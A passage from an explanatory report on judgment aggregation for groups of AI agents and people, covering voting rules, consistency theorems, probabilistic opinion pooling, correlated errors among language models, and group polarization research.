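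However, a unanimity rule gives every agent a veto. If each of ten agents wrongly objects to a sound item 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the group rejects about 65 percent of sound items. The rule also keeps the group's conclusions consistent only for some logical connections between questions. Suppose a program may go into internal use if it passes at least one of two tests, and one agent thinks it passed only the first while another thinks it passed only the second. The group denies that the program passed either test but accepts that it may go into internal use. Accepting a statement whenever any agent does would solve this problem, but it would create a similar inconsistency if the program had to pass both tests.

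Unlike people, AI agents have no obvious fairness claim to an equal say. If one model is much more accurate than the others, a designer could adopt its answers, which are consistent whenever the model is. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which an appointed authority decides only when the group's votes conflict, and the other members can appeal. A stronger model could be that authority, but the group would then depend on one model in exactly the cases where its members disagree. If the members are copies of the same model, there is no basis for choosing one over another.

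Giving agents unequal weights does little to solve the problem. If Agent 1 has three votes and the other two have two each, any two agents still outvote the third, so the profile in the proof gives the same contradiction. With three agents, weighted voting avoids it only if one agent has at least half of the votes. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, prove a stronger result for certain closely connected agendas. If a rule follows unanimous votes, treats a statement and its denial alike, and always gives complete and consistent answers, it must always match one fixed member's answers. This holds even when every question is about what must or may be true rather than what is true, so letting agents answer "possibly" or "necessarily" does not guarantee that a group can avoid the problem.

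If a group is allowed to be inconsistent, it can produce a report that an operator cannot act on. For example, the group might conclude that a program is secure and tested, that secure and tested programs are ready for release, and that this program is not ready. If people read each answer separately, an occasional contradiction may do no harm, and it can draw attention to a real disagreement. List and Pettit reject inconsistency, and they also reject letting a group accept its majority answers but not what follows from them, because the group would contradict itself as soon as anybody drew the implications.

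A more attractive option is to keep the answers consistent but let the group leave some questions open. If it accepts only what all its members accept, it can never contradict itself. In the three-agent profile, though, it would decide nothing. List and Pettit warn that a group which acts only on broad agreement would be in "a state of suspended animation". That is less of a problem for AI agents when there are few enough undecided cases for a person to take over.

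Universality is the last of the six conditions. List and Pettit call it "scarcely contestable" because a fully satisfactory rule should not depend on which opinions the members hold. But a designer might accept majority voting if the combinations of opinions that cause problems for it never came up in practice.

### Profiles that line up

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identified a kind of profile for which majority voting produces consistent conclusions. A profile is unidimensionally aligned if the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. Suppose five agents review a change to a program and agree that it should go ahead if and only if the tests are adequate and there are no serious bugs.

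| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No serious bugs? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The agents are ordered from most lenient to strictest. Agent 3, in the middle, is on the majority side of every question, because any side without the middle agent has at most two members. The group's answers are therefore the same as Agent 3's, and they are consistent because Agent 3 is consistent. In any aligned group with an odd number of members, at least one member endorses the group's whole set of answers, so unanimous rejection cannot occur. With an even number, the group accepts whatever the two middle members agree on, and the vote is tied wherever they differ.

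List also proved that majority voting is the only rule that works on all aligned profiles, satisfies anonymity and systematicity, and gives consistent answers that are complete except for ties. Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. For example, if an agenda divides into logically unrelated parts, the majority's answers are still consistent when the members are aligned in a different order for each part.

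The profile in the three-agent proof cannot be aligned. In an aligned profile, an agent that disagrees with the other two must stand at one end of the line. Agent 3 is alone on p, Agent 2 on q, and Agent 1 on "p and q", so all three would need to stand at an end, and a line has only two. An operator with three agents can check for alignment by looking for an agent that was never alone, since that agent can stand in the middle.

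The same idea applies to numbers. Dietrich and List show that medians are consistent if the members can be ordered so that their estimates of each quantity only rise or only fall. The three GDP experts do not meet this condition. When they are ordered by their estimates of output per worker, their estimates of the number of workers fall from 39 to 26 to 25 million, but their GDP estimates fall from 3,393 to 2,756 billion euros and then rise to 2,900 billion.

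Members can be aligned while giving different answers, as long as they agree on what they are disagreeing about. List's example is a political group whose members take positions between "most liberal" and "most conservative". Each statement has a threshold on this scale, and everyone on one side of the threshold accepts the statement. Discussion might help members find such a scale, even if they keep different positions on it.

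Some evidence from people supports this hope. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) measured how close people's preferences were to being single-peaked before and after discussion in Deliberative Polls. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged along a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite. Discussion brought preferences closer to this pattern, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement alone did not explain the change. However, the study concerned rankings of options, and alignment of yes/no judgments is a similar but separate condition.

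*Deliberation Challenges Received Wisdom*, a summary of a 2021 article by Rad and Roy, reports that rational deliberation does not always improve group preferences. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) models agents that influence one another's preferences. Leaving ties aside, the agents can be drawn toward a shared response only if it beats every other response in pairwise comparisons weighted by influence. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single response attracts them, so influence alone does not remove the cycle in this model.

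A designer who relies on alignment also loses some of the benefit of having several agents. In the library review from the first section, the agents did not align because each found a different fault. Agents that differ only in how strict they are will align, but they are less likely to notice different things. And if agents align because they copy one another during discussion, the group becomes consistent but no better informed.

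### Tolerating a few inconsistencies

A designer might accept a rule that produces contradictory conclusions only once in ten thousand cases. Researchers on multi-agent systems had hoped that paradoxes would be rare enough to accept. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) tests this idea mathematically for the statements p, q and "p and q". It assumes that each member's opinions on p and q are independent coin flips and that the group uses the same rule for all three statements.

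A 2019 paper proved that a rule which is almost always consistent must almost always give the same result as either a constant rule or an oligarchy. A constant rule gives the same answer whatever the members think. An oligarchy accepts a statement exactly when every member of a fixed subgroup accepts it. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship, and an oligarchy of everyone is the veto rule described above. The bounds in an earlier theorem by Nehama weakened as the number of voters grew, which left open the possibility that large groups could do better. The 2019 result does not depend on the number of voters.

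*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extends this result to every agenda of yes/no questions. Members' answers no longer have to be coin flips, as long as every consistent set of answers has some chance of occurring. A rule that is almost always consistent is then close to one that is always consistent, though the second rule may have to treat different questions differently. For example, suppose a group judges p, q, and "not both p and q". If at most 60 percent of all members say "yes" to a statement, the group accepts it only when Agents 1 and 2 both say "yes". Otherwise, the group accepts it when either of them does. In a large group with coin-flip opinions, about half the members accept p, half accept q, and three-quarters accept "not both". The rule therefore almost always requires both agents for the first two statements and either one for the third,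 and this combination is always consistent.

In *Classification aggregation*, Filmus (2026) considers groups that sort objects into categories and must leave no category empty, as an AI group might when assigning tasks so that every team has something to do. Suppose the group decides each object separately, almost never leaves a category empty, and doesn't almost always put any object in the same category. Such a group must almost always copy one fixed member, possibly with the category names switched around, unless there are just two objects and two categories. Filmus proves a similar result for groups that decide which objects belong together, as agents might do with duplicate bug reports. If the group's decisions are almost always consistent with each other and no pair is almost always kept apart, the rule is close to an oligarchy.

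Majority votes can still be consistent in practice despite these theorems. In one of the calculations from the previous section, 1,001 voters each had a 55 percent chance of accepting both premises, and the majorities were inconsistent only 0.1 percent of the time. This fits the theorems, because such a group almost always accepts both premises and the conclusion, which makes its majority vote close to a constant rule.

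The theorems also assume that each member's answers are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. But when agents examine the facts, their answers change together from one case to the next. Dietrich and List prove that the chance of an inconsistent majority shrinks toward zero as the group grows if members are independent once the facts are given, and each is more likely than not to be right on every yes/no question, including the conclusion. This is because the majority becomes ever more likely to be right on every question, and the true answers are consistent with one another. Such a group can avoid contradictions without copying one member or always giving the same answer. However, Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic", because shared evidence can mislead all the members at once.

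The "almost always" in the theorems also doesn't correspond to any error rate that an operator could measure. In the general result by Alekseev and Filmus, the permitted rate of inconsistency shrinks extremely fast as the required match to an exactly consistent rule gets closer. A rule that gives inconsistent results in one case out of a thousand might therefore still be far from any dictatorship or oligarchy. Filmus conjectures that much tighter bounds hold, perhaps with the inconsistency rate directly proportional to the distance from an exactly consistent rule, as in a comparable theorem about ranking candidates.

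## Procedures that keep the group's answers consistent

A group can avoid contradicting itself by dropping one of the conditions in the impossibility theorems, usually the requirement to decide each question separately. Several procedures do this, and they can produce different answers from the same votes. In the three-agent profile, agent A accepts only premises p and q, agent B only p and r, and agent C only q and r. The conclusion c holds exactly when all three premises hold, so every agent rejects it.

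| Procedure | p | q | r | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conclusion-based | No answer | No answer | No answer | No |
| Sequential, in the order p, q, r, c | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential, in the order c, p, q, r | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Smallest total distance | Tied | Tied | Tied | No |
| Most frequent full set | Tied | Tied | Tied | No |
| Threshold above three-quarters | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No |

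### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The premise-based procedure accepts c although all three agents reject it. Like Judge 1 in the contract case, any of them could prevent this by misreporting one premise. Dietrich and List point out that nobody can manipulate the group's answers to the premises, because a false report about a premise can only move the group away from the agent's real opinion of it. Agents who care about each premise more than about c therefore have no reason to misreport.

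The choice of premises also affects the result. In the GDP example, Dietrich and List use the medians for output per worker and the number of workers as premises, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. If GDP and the number of workers were the premises, the group would keep the median GDP of 2,900 billion euros and derive an output of about 112 thousand euros per worker. Choosing premises is no problem when some quantities clearly depend on others, but in a complex system such as the climate, it may be unclear which do. Grossi and Pigozzi add that the premises should be logically independent, since majority votes on linked premises could contradict one another.

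Premises can also rest on further premises, and Bovens and Rabinowicz show in *Democracy and Argument* that the result can depend on the level at which the group votes. Suppose a program is ready if it has passed at least one of two security tests and at least one of two speed tests. One agent thinks it passed only the first test of each kind, another thinks it passed only the second of each, and a third thinks it failed all four. A group that votes on the four tests rejects the program, because for each test, two of the three agents think the program failed. But two agents think it passed a security test and two think it passed a speed test, so a group that votes on those two points approves it.

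The conclusion-based procedure avoids these difficulties. It rejects c by three votes to none, and no agent can gain by misreporting its opinion of c. However, it gives no reasons, so a developer whose library fails the review does not learn what to fix. The operator cannot attach the majority's opinions of the premises as reasons, because in this profile those opinions imply that c is true. Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask what happens if voters ignore the prescribed criteria or add their own. A review agent might reject a library for its coding style, and its vote on the conclusion would not reveal this.

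### Deciding the questions in order

In a sequential procedure, the group votes on one question at a time. It keeps each majority answer unless that answer contradicts earlier ones, in which case it adopts the answer that the earlier ones imply. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the group considers the premises first.

If the three agents vote in the order c, p, q, r, they unanimously reject c and then accept p and q. These answers rule out r, so the group denies r although two of the three agents accept it. The group's answers are then exactly agent A's. The order c, p, r, q gives agent B's answers, and c, q, r, p gives agent C's. With these votes, the group always overrules its majority on the last question. It accepts c only in the six of 24 possible orders that put c last.

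A group that votes on the conclusion first may still have to reject an opinion that all its members hold. Suppose the judges in the contract case must also decide whether the plaintiff sued in time, and all three believe the plaintiff did. The court first rejects liability by two votes to one, then finds that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. To stay consistent, it must conclude that the plaintiff sued too late, which no judge believes.

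Grossi and Pigozzi retell an example in which three presidents consider whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to act against it, and whether they should act if and only if it has them. If they vote on the weapons first, they conclude that there are none and take no action. If they vote on the action first, they act and must then conclude that the weapons exist, although two of the three believe they do not. Whoever sets the order can decide the outcome. In an AI workflow, the order may be the one in which the questions appear on a form. An operator who has stored every agent's answers can rerun the procedure in every order and check whether the conclusion changes.

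### Choosing a complete set of answers

Another approach is to choose among complete, consistent sets of answers. A distance-based rule chooses the set closest to the members' sets overall. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of questions on which two sets differ. The eight consistent sets in the three-agent example have the following distances.

| Premises accepted | c | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total |
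|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q (agent A's set) | No | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p and r (agent B's set) | No | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| q and r (agent C's set) | No | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| p only | No | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| q only | No | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| r only | No | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p, q and r | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| None | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The agents' own sets tie for first place. All three agents reject c, so the tie-breaker only determines which premise the group rejects. In the contract case, Grossi and Pigozzi find a similar tie between the judges' own sets. The defendant is liable in one of those sets, so the tie-breaker decides the verdict. Judge 1, who thinks there was a contract but no breach, can avoid the risk of a liable verdict by claiming there was no contract either. Judge 2's set then wins outright, with a total distance of 3, and the defendant is not liable.

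When c requires every premise, this rule never accepts c if every member rejects it. Changing c to "no" in the set that accepts everything removes one disagreement with every member. Changing a premise that at least one member rejects to "no" as well adds one disagreement with each member who accepts that premise and removes one with each member who rejects it. Since at least one member rejects the premise, the second change adds fewer disagreements than the first removes. The total distance therefore falls, so the set that accepts c cannot be the closest.

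This protection depends on counting every question equally. If c counted for less than a third as much as each premise, the rule would accept c in the three-agent example. Repeating the premises has the same effect. If the agenda listed each premise in four wordings, accepting everything would have a total distance of 15, compared with 16 for each agent's own set. A checklist with many overlapping items could do this by accident.

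A simpler procedure is to adopt the complete set of answers that the most members gave. The result is always consistent, and at least one member endorses all of it, so the group can never adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. In the three-agent profile, each agent's set has one supporter, so the three sets tie again, and c is rejected in all of them.

The procedure gives no weight to near-agreement, which is a serious drawback on long agendas. Suppose seven agents fill in a checklist of 20 items. Five of them agree except that each departs from the others on a different item. The remaining two give identical answers that differ from everyone else's on half the list. Those two win because no other set of answers has more than one supporter. Copies of one model are especially likely to give identical answers, so in a mixed group this procedure may favor the model with the most copies.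 An agent whose own set has no other supporters can also manipulate the result by backing the leading set it dislikes least.

### Raising the threshold

A group can also set a minimum level of support for accepting an answer, and leave the question open when no answer reaches it. According to Grossi and Pigozzi, an answer needs the support of more than n − n/k of the n members, where k is the size of the largest set of answers that conflict together but become compatible if any one is removed. In the example, p, q, r and the denial of c form such a set, so k is 4 and an answer needs the support of more than three-quarters of the members. By the same counting argument as for Nehring's threshold, if all four answers had that much support, at least one member would have to accept all four and so be inconsistent.

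In a group of three, more than three-quarters means everyone. The agents therefore reject c but leave p, q and r undecided, so the developer again learns only that the library failed. This threshold is higher than those commonly used with AI agents. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* sets its supermajority at 66 percent. If the 66 percent threshold applied to each question in the example, two supporters out of three would be enough, and the group would accept all three premises and still reject c.

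With 20 premises, k is 21 and the required share exceeds 95 percent. Even then, the group may fail to accept what follows from its own answers. Suppose ten agents vote on p, q and r, and two agents reject each premise, a different two each time. Each premise passes with 80 percent of the vote. Only four agents accept c, so the group leaves c open although its answers imply it. An operator who infers c from those answers would approve something that six of the ten agents reject.

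### Probabilities instead of yes and no

Agents give a program more information when they report probabilities instead of votes. In the earlier example, each agent gave a probability of 90 percent to each premise it accepted, 10 percent to the one it rejected, and therefore 8.1 percent to c. The group's probability for c depends heavily on how the program combines the agents' probabilities.

| Method | Each premise | c |
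|---|---|---|
| Average the agents' whole distributions | 63% | 8.1% |
| Average each premise, then multiply | 63% | 25.4% |
| Geometric pooling | 68% | 31% |
| Multiplicative pooling | 90% | 73% |

Each agent's distribution gives a probability to each of the eight combinations of true and false premises. The first method, linear pooling, averages these distributions. All three agents put c at 8.1 percent, so the average does too, and an average of consistent distributions is always consistent. In *Consensus in Motion*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025) consider methods that decide each question separately and respect any certainty that all members could share. They prove that for a wide class of linked questions, every such method is a weighted average. Unlike in yes/no voting, such a method doesn't have to make one member a dictator.

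Linear pooling can still give the group an opinion that no member holds. Pivato (2008), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Probabilistic Judgement Aggregation*, notes that it does not preserve independence unless one member has all the weight. In the example, the group gives p and q 63 percent each but gives both together only 33 percent, whereas independence would imply 40 percent. If the group learned that p was true, its probability for q would fall from 63 to 52 percent, although no agent sees any connection between the two. The probability falls because learning p reduces the weight of agent C's opinion, and C doubted p but was confident in q. If each agent learned p before the program averaged their opinions, q would stay at 63 percent. Gordienko and colleagues show that the order of learning and averaging makes no difference if the members all gave the same probability to what they later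 learned.

The second method starts with the premises. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, suggest pooling opinions about basic events first and letting the results constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. But if the average for each premise is 63 percent, c could still have any probability from zero to 63 percent. The 25 percent figure assumes that the premises are independent. Under the same assumption, this method can also put c above 50 percent when every agent puts it below. If each agent gives 45 percent to a different premise and 99 percent to the other two, each gives c about 44 percent, but the group gives it 53 percent.

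Geometric and multiplicative pooling both multiply the agents' probabilities for each combination of premises. Geometric pooling then takes a root (the cube root for three agents), and both methods rescale the results to add to 100 percent. Multiplicative pooling suits agents with separate evidence, whose agreement should make the group more confident. Geometric pooling suits agents that have all seen the same evidence, which the group should count only once. Dietrich and List argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that both methods can be justified as ways to reach the truth, depending on what information the members have, but that linear pooling can be justified only as a procedure. With multiplicative pooling, however, the group gives c a probability of 73 percent when every member gives it 8 percent.

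*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) also discusses imprecise pooling, in which the group can report a range instead of a single figure. In the example, a range covering all the members' opinions would run from 10 to 90 percent for each premise, but the conclusion, c, would stay at 8.1 percent. This would show an operator that the agents disagree about the premises but agree on the conclusion.

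The original contradiction returns if the program converts pooled probabilities to yes-or-no answers. With linear pooling and a cutoff of 50 percent, the group accepts p, q and r and rejects c. Pivato argues that such conversions are generally impossible to do properly and usually unnecessary. An operator deciding whether to act on c can use the probability of c without a yes or no for each premise.

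With more than two options, pooling probabilities can also favor an answer that is no agent's first choice, as Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues note in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026). Suppose one agent gives 55 percent to X and 45 percent to Z, and another gives 55 percent to Y and 45 percent to Z. Z has the highest average, at 45 percent, while X and Y each average 27.5 percent. Z may be a sensible compromise, but neither agent would endorse it if asked directly.

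Where possible, agents should share their evidence as well as their probabilities. In Pivato's example, one juror knows that a point lies in the western half of a square, and another knows that it lies in the southern half. Each gives a 50 percent chance that the point lies in the southwest quarter, so any average of their answers is also 50 percent, but their combined evidence makes it certain that the point is there. Exchanging probabilities would be enough in this case, because the first juror could infer that the second knows the point is in the south. If the second knew it was in the north, its answer would have been zero. But if the question is whether the point lies in either the southwest or the northeast quarter, each juror would answer 50 percent whichever half it knew about, so neither would learn anything from the other's answer.

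### Which procedure finds the truth

The earlier calculation for the three-agent profile gave c a 73 percent chance of being true if the agents are right 90 percent of the time. Multiplicative pooling gives the same figure because it also treats the agents' opinions as independent evidence. Grossi and Pigozzi report Nehring's argument that a group can be right to overrule its members when the premises are independent, because the members' votes on the premises already contain all the relevant information about the conclusion.

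That calculation covers only one pattern of votes. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures over all possible patterns. In its basic model, a department decides whether a candidate deserves tenure, which requires both good teaching and good research. Each voter judges each point correctly with the same probability, independently of everything else.

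They find that the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. For the conclusion-based procedure to do this, a majority of voters must each be right about both premises. Whenever that happens, majorities are also right about teaching and about research separately, so the premise-based procedure succeeds too. It can also succeed when those two majorities consist of different people. If voters are between 50 and about 71 percent accurate on each premise, then as the group grows, the premise-based procedure comes to reach the truth for the right reasons almost always, and the conclusion-based procedure almost never.

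If only the verdict matters, the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes better, especially when there are few voters, they are not very accurate, and the conclusion is unlikely to be true. Suppose a candidate teaches well but does poor research. A voter who misjudges both will still correctly reject the candidate. Mistaken judgments can lead to a correct verdict in this way only when the conclusion is false.

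The same calculation for three agents and three premises, each with an even chance of being true, shows how much accuracy matters.

| | Agents right 70% of the time | Agents right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, premise-based | 87.0% | 98.0% |
| Correct verdicts, conclusion-based | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| True conclusions accepted, premise-based | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| True conclusions accepted, conclusion-based | 27.2% | 81.9% |
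| False conclusions accepted, premise-based | 7.4% | 1.2% |
| False conclusions accepted, conclusion-based | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The overall accuracy figures are misleading on their own because only one conclusion in eight is true here. A group that rejected every conclusion would be right 87.5 percent of the time, more often than the premise-based procedure with the less accurate agents. A group that votes on the premises accepts more true conclusions than one that votes on the conclusion, but also more false ones. For a security review, where wrong approvals are the greater danger, an operator with mediocre agents has good reason to prefer a vote on the conclusion.

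### Shared errors

The case for using many agents usually rests on a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters judge a yes/no question independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority is more accurate than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. Dietrich and List's 2026 version uses the median to extend this to several linked questions with numerical answers. It requires each member to be more likely than not to avoid overestimating the true value, and more likely than not to avoid underestimating it.

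They then prove a version that allows for shared influences, such as common evidence that misleads everyone. This version only requires members to tend toward competence. For example, situations in which they are right 70 percent of the time must be at least as common as situations in which they are right 30 percent of the time. Larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below 100 percent. If members are right 70 percent of the time in four situations out of five and 30 percent of the time in the fifth, one member is right 62 percent of the time overall. A very large group is right about 80 percent of the time, because the majority is almost always wrong in the misleading situations.

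*Odds Law (2026)* distinguishes two kinds of shared influence. The first makes some cases harder but never pushes the members' accuracy below one half, so the majority still approaches the truth as the group grows, only more slowly. The second leads most members to the same mistake in some situations, which limits how accurate the majority can become.

One measure of how much the members duplicate one another is the effective number of independent voters:

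n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for independent voters with the same error rates, and the best single model scored 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time.

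Shared errors also appear outside test questions. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily stock recommendations. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock in a calm market, all three recommendations were "buy" 97 percent of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected from independent models. These figures come from one period and mostly from technology stocks, so the correlation may be lower elsewhere.

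Copies of one model are usually even more alike. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analyzed 174,384 yes/no votes by 28 models that checked facts, mathematics and code, or screened answers for truthfulness. They estimated the correlation between the underlying scores that their statistical model assumes behind each vote. It averaged 0.84 between repeated samples of the same model, with a median of 1.00, and about 0.6 between open-weight models from different families. Taking a majority of three samples from one model brought almost no benefit. In Li and Hai's model, an unlimited number of agents with accuracy p and correlation ρ would still be wrong with probability

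Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For agents that are right 80 percent of the time, this is about 18 percent at a correlation of 0.84 and 14 percent at 0.6, compared with 20 percent for a single agent.

Li and Hai also found that errors did less harm when they chose the voting threshold according to the relative harm of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Their measure of harm fell from 60.25 to 52.50, and to 50.77 when they also took shared errors into account. They warn that if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it seems.

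Shared errors also weaken the case for accepting c in the three-agent profile. Suppose one premise in five is misleading to all the agents, and each agent is right about 90 percent of ordinary premises but only 30 percent of misleading ones, for an average accuracy of 78 percent. If their errors were independent, three premises that each passed by two votes to one would all be true with a probability of about 47 percent. With these shared errors, the probability is about 31 percent, even if whether one premise is misleading is independent of whether the others are. Misleading premises split the agents more often than ordinary ones do, so a split vote makes it more likely that the premise is misleading.

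Better ways of combining answers do not always solve this problem. Kohli found that standard methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the actual majority and independent voters, even when given the correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority scored only 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent. When models were wrong about the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

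Rozza and colleagues got more encouraging results by pooling the answers of nine small models and giving more weight to models whose answers fit the overall pattern of agreement. On 1,560 questions, the group scored 76.9 percent, 2.0 points above its best member. Keeping each model's probabilities instead of only its first choice accounted for 8.4 points of the improvement over a plain majority vote, and weighting the models added 5.5.

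A program can also compare the agents' reasons instead of counting their answers. In Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, a program merges matching steps from the agents' reasoning into a tree, and an auditing model compares the arguments where they diverge. Across four multi-agent systems, this method scored on average about three percentage points higher than majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the correct answer about 65 percent of the time. But the result depends heavily on the auditor, which may choose the same wrong argument as the agents if it shares their misconceptions.

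### How the procedures compare

The table assumes that c requires every premise, that the premises are logically independent, and that the number of agents is odd.

| Procedure | Is the output consistent? | Can every member reject the conclusion? | Does it come with reasons? | Can members manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes, the group's answers to the premises | Yes on the conclusion, no on the premises |
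| Conclusion-based | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sequential | Yes | Yes if the conclusion comes last; otherwise the group may overrule everyone on a premise | Yes, but they depend on the order | Yes, and so can whoever sets the order |
| Smallest total Hamming distance | Yes | No if all questions count equally | Yes, after breaking any tie | Yes |
| Most frequent full set | Yes | No | Yes, one member's complete set | Yes |
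| Threshold above k − 1 out of k | Yes, but often incomplete | No | Only for premises that reach the threshold | No |
| Average of whole distributions | Yes, until a program converts each answer to yes or no | No | Yes, as probabilities, but possibly with links that no member sees | Yes, by exaggerating |
| Average of premises, then multiplication | Yes, until a program converts each answer to yes or no | Yes | Yes, as probabilities | Yes, by exaggerating |

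## Why human groups become more extreme after discussion

The procedures in the previous section combine fixed opinions. When people talk before they decide, their opinions change, and a group that leans one way at the start tends to lean further that way by the end. Psychologists came across this effect while studying how groups handle risk.

### From risky shift to group polarization

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave people twelve written dilemmas. In one, an engineer with a secure job could join a new company that might pay much more or might fail. Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk. They answered alone, discussed each dilemma in a group until everyone agreed, and then answered alone again. Twelve of the 13 groups took more risk than their members had on average, even though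 committees had a reputation for caution. The members' private answers after the discussion were also riskier than their first ones.

Psychologists called this the risky shift, but on some dilemmas groups became more cautious. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect was not limited to risk. They had French secondary school students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3, first alone and then in groups that had to agree on one rating. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude give the averages in *Group-Induced Extremization*.

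| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to de Gaulle | +0.90 | +1.18 |
| Attitude to Americans | −0.61 | −1.09 |

The students began mildly in favor of de Gaulle and mildly against Americans, and discussion strengthened each attitude by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

Lamm and his co-authors reviewed ten published studies, all of which found this shift. In the studies that included a comparison group, people who answered twice without a discussion did not shift. The effect was stronger toward risk than toward caution. In one study with a seven-point scale, answers to dilemmas on which most people favored risk moved from 2.42 to 1.67, toward the risky end. Where most people favored caution, answers moved only from 5.27 to 5.45, which was not statistically significant.

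### Choice shift, group polarization and opposed camps

Suppose four people privately rate a proposal 6, 7, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. After a discussion, they agree on a joint rating of 8.5. This is 1.5 points above their earlier average, a difference called a choice shift. If their private ratings have not changed, there has been no group polarization, and the group has adopted a higher rating than any member would give. If their private ratings have risen to 8, 8.5, 8.5 and 9, group polarization has also occurred, and two members fully endorse the joint rating.

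Choice shifts and polarization often occur together. Moscovici and Zavalloni, like two other teams in the review, asked participants for their private opinions again after the group had agreed, and found that the shift persisted. But one effect does not guarantee the other. The experiment in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* (1984) supported treating choice shifts as a property of groups and polarization as a property of individuals.

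In everyday speech, "polarization" usually means that two camps move apart. If two members of a group go from 3 to 1 and two others go from 7 to 9, the group has split, but its average is still 5, so this is not group polarization. Brauer (1995) makes the same distinction between polarization among people who hold similar opinions and polarization that results from conflict between groups.

Group polarization can still widen the divide between opposing sides if each side talks only among itself. In a 1970 experiment by David Myers and George Bishop, students with more prejudiced and less prejudiced racial attitudes discussed race relations in separate groups. The gap between the two sets of groups grew from about 4 points to about 6.4 on a 19-point scale. When opponents talk to each other, their views tend to converge. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments in which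 researchers put 455 undergraduates into groups with similar numbers on each side of an issue. The two sides moved strongly toward each other. The groups' averages also became more extreme, but this effect was much smaller.

A group's average can become more extreme even when none of its members does. Lamm and his co-authors illustrate this with four people on a scale from −5 to +5.

| | Before | After |
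|---|---|---|
| Member A | +5 | +5 |
| Member B | +2 | +2 |
| Member C | +1 | +1 |
| Member D | −2 | 0 |
| Group average | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Average distance from neutral | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Only member D, who was alone on the negative side, has moved. D became more moderate, which raised the group's average. Lamm and his co-authors argue that much of the early evidence reflects minorities giving in to majorities like this, whether because they heard more arguments for the majority's side or because they felt pressure to agree. This cannot be the whole explanation, because groups can also polarize when all their members start on the same side.

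### Juries that exceed their most severe member

*Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), a study of damage awards, is the human study that comes closest to showing a group reach a conclusion that no member supports. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service, about six per jury. Jurors first judged a case alone, then deliberated to reach a joint verdict. The juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than their median juror's initial figure. In 27 percent of cases, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any juror had named before deliberation.

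A comparison with the median overstates how much discussion changed, because the dollar amounts jurors name are very uneven. Suppose six jurors name $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. Their median is $150,000, but their average is $975,000, so a jury that averaged its members' amounts would seem to have become far more severe. The 27 percent figure doesn't have this weakness, since an average reaches the highest amount only if all the jurors agree.

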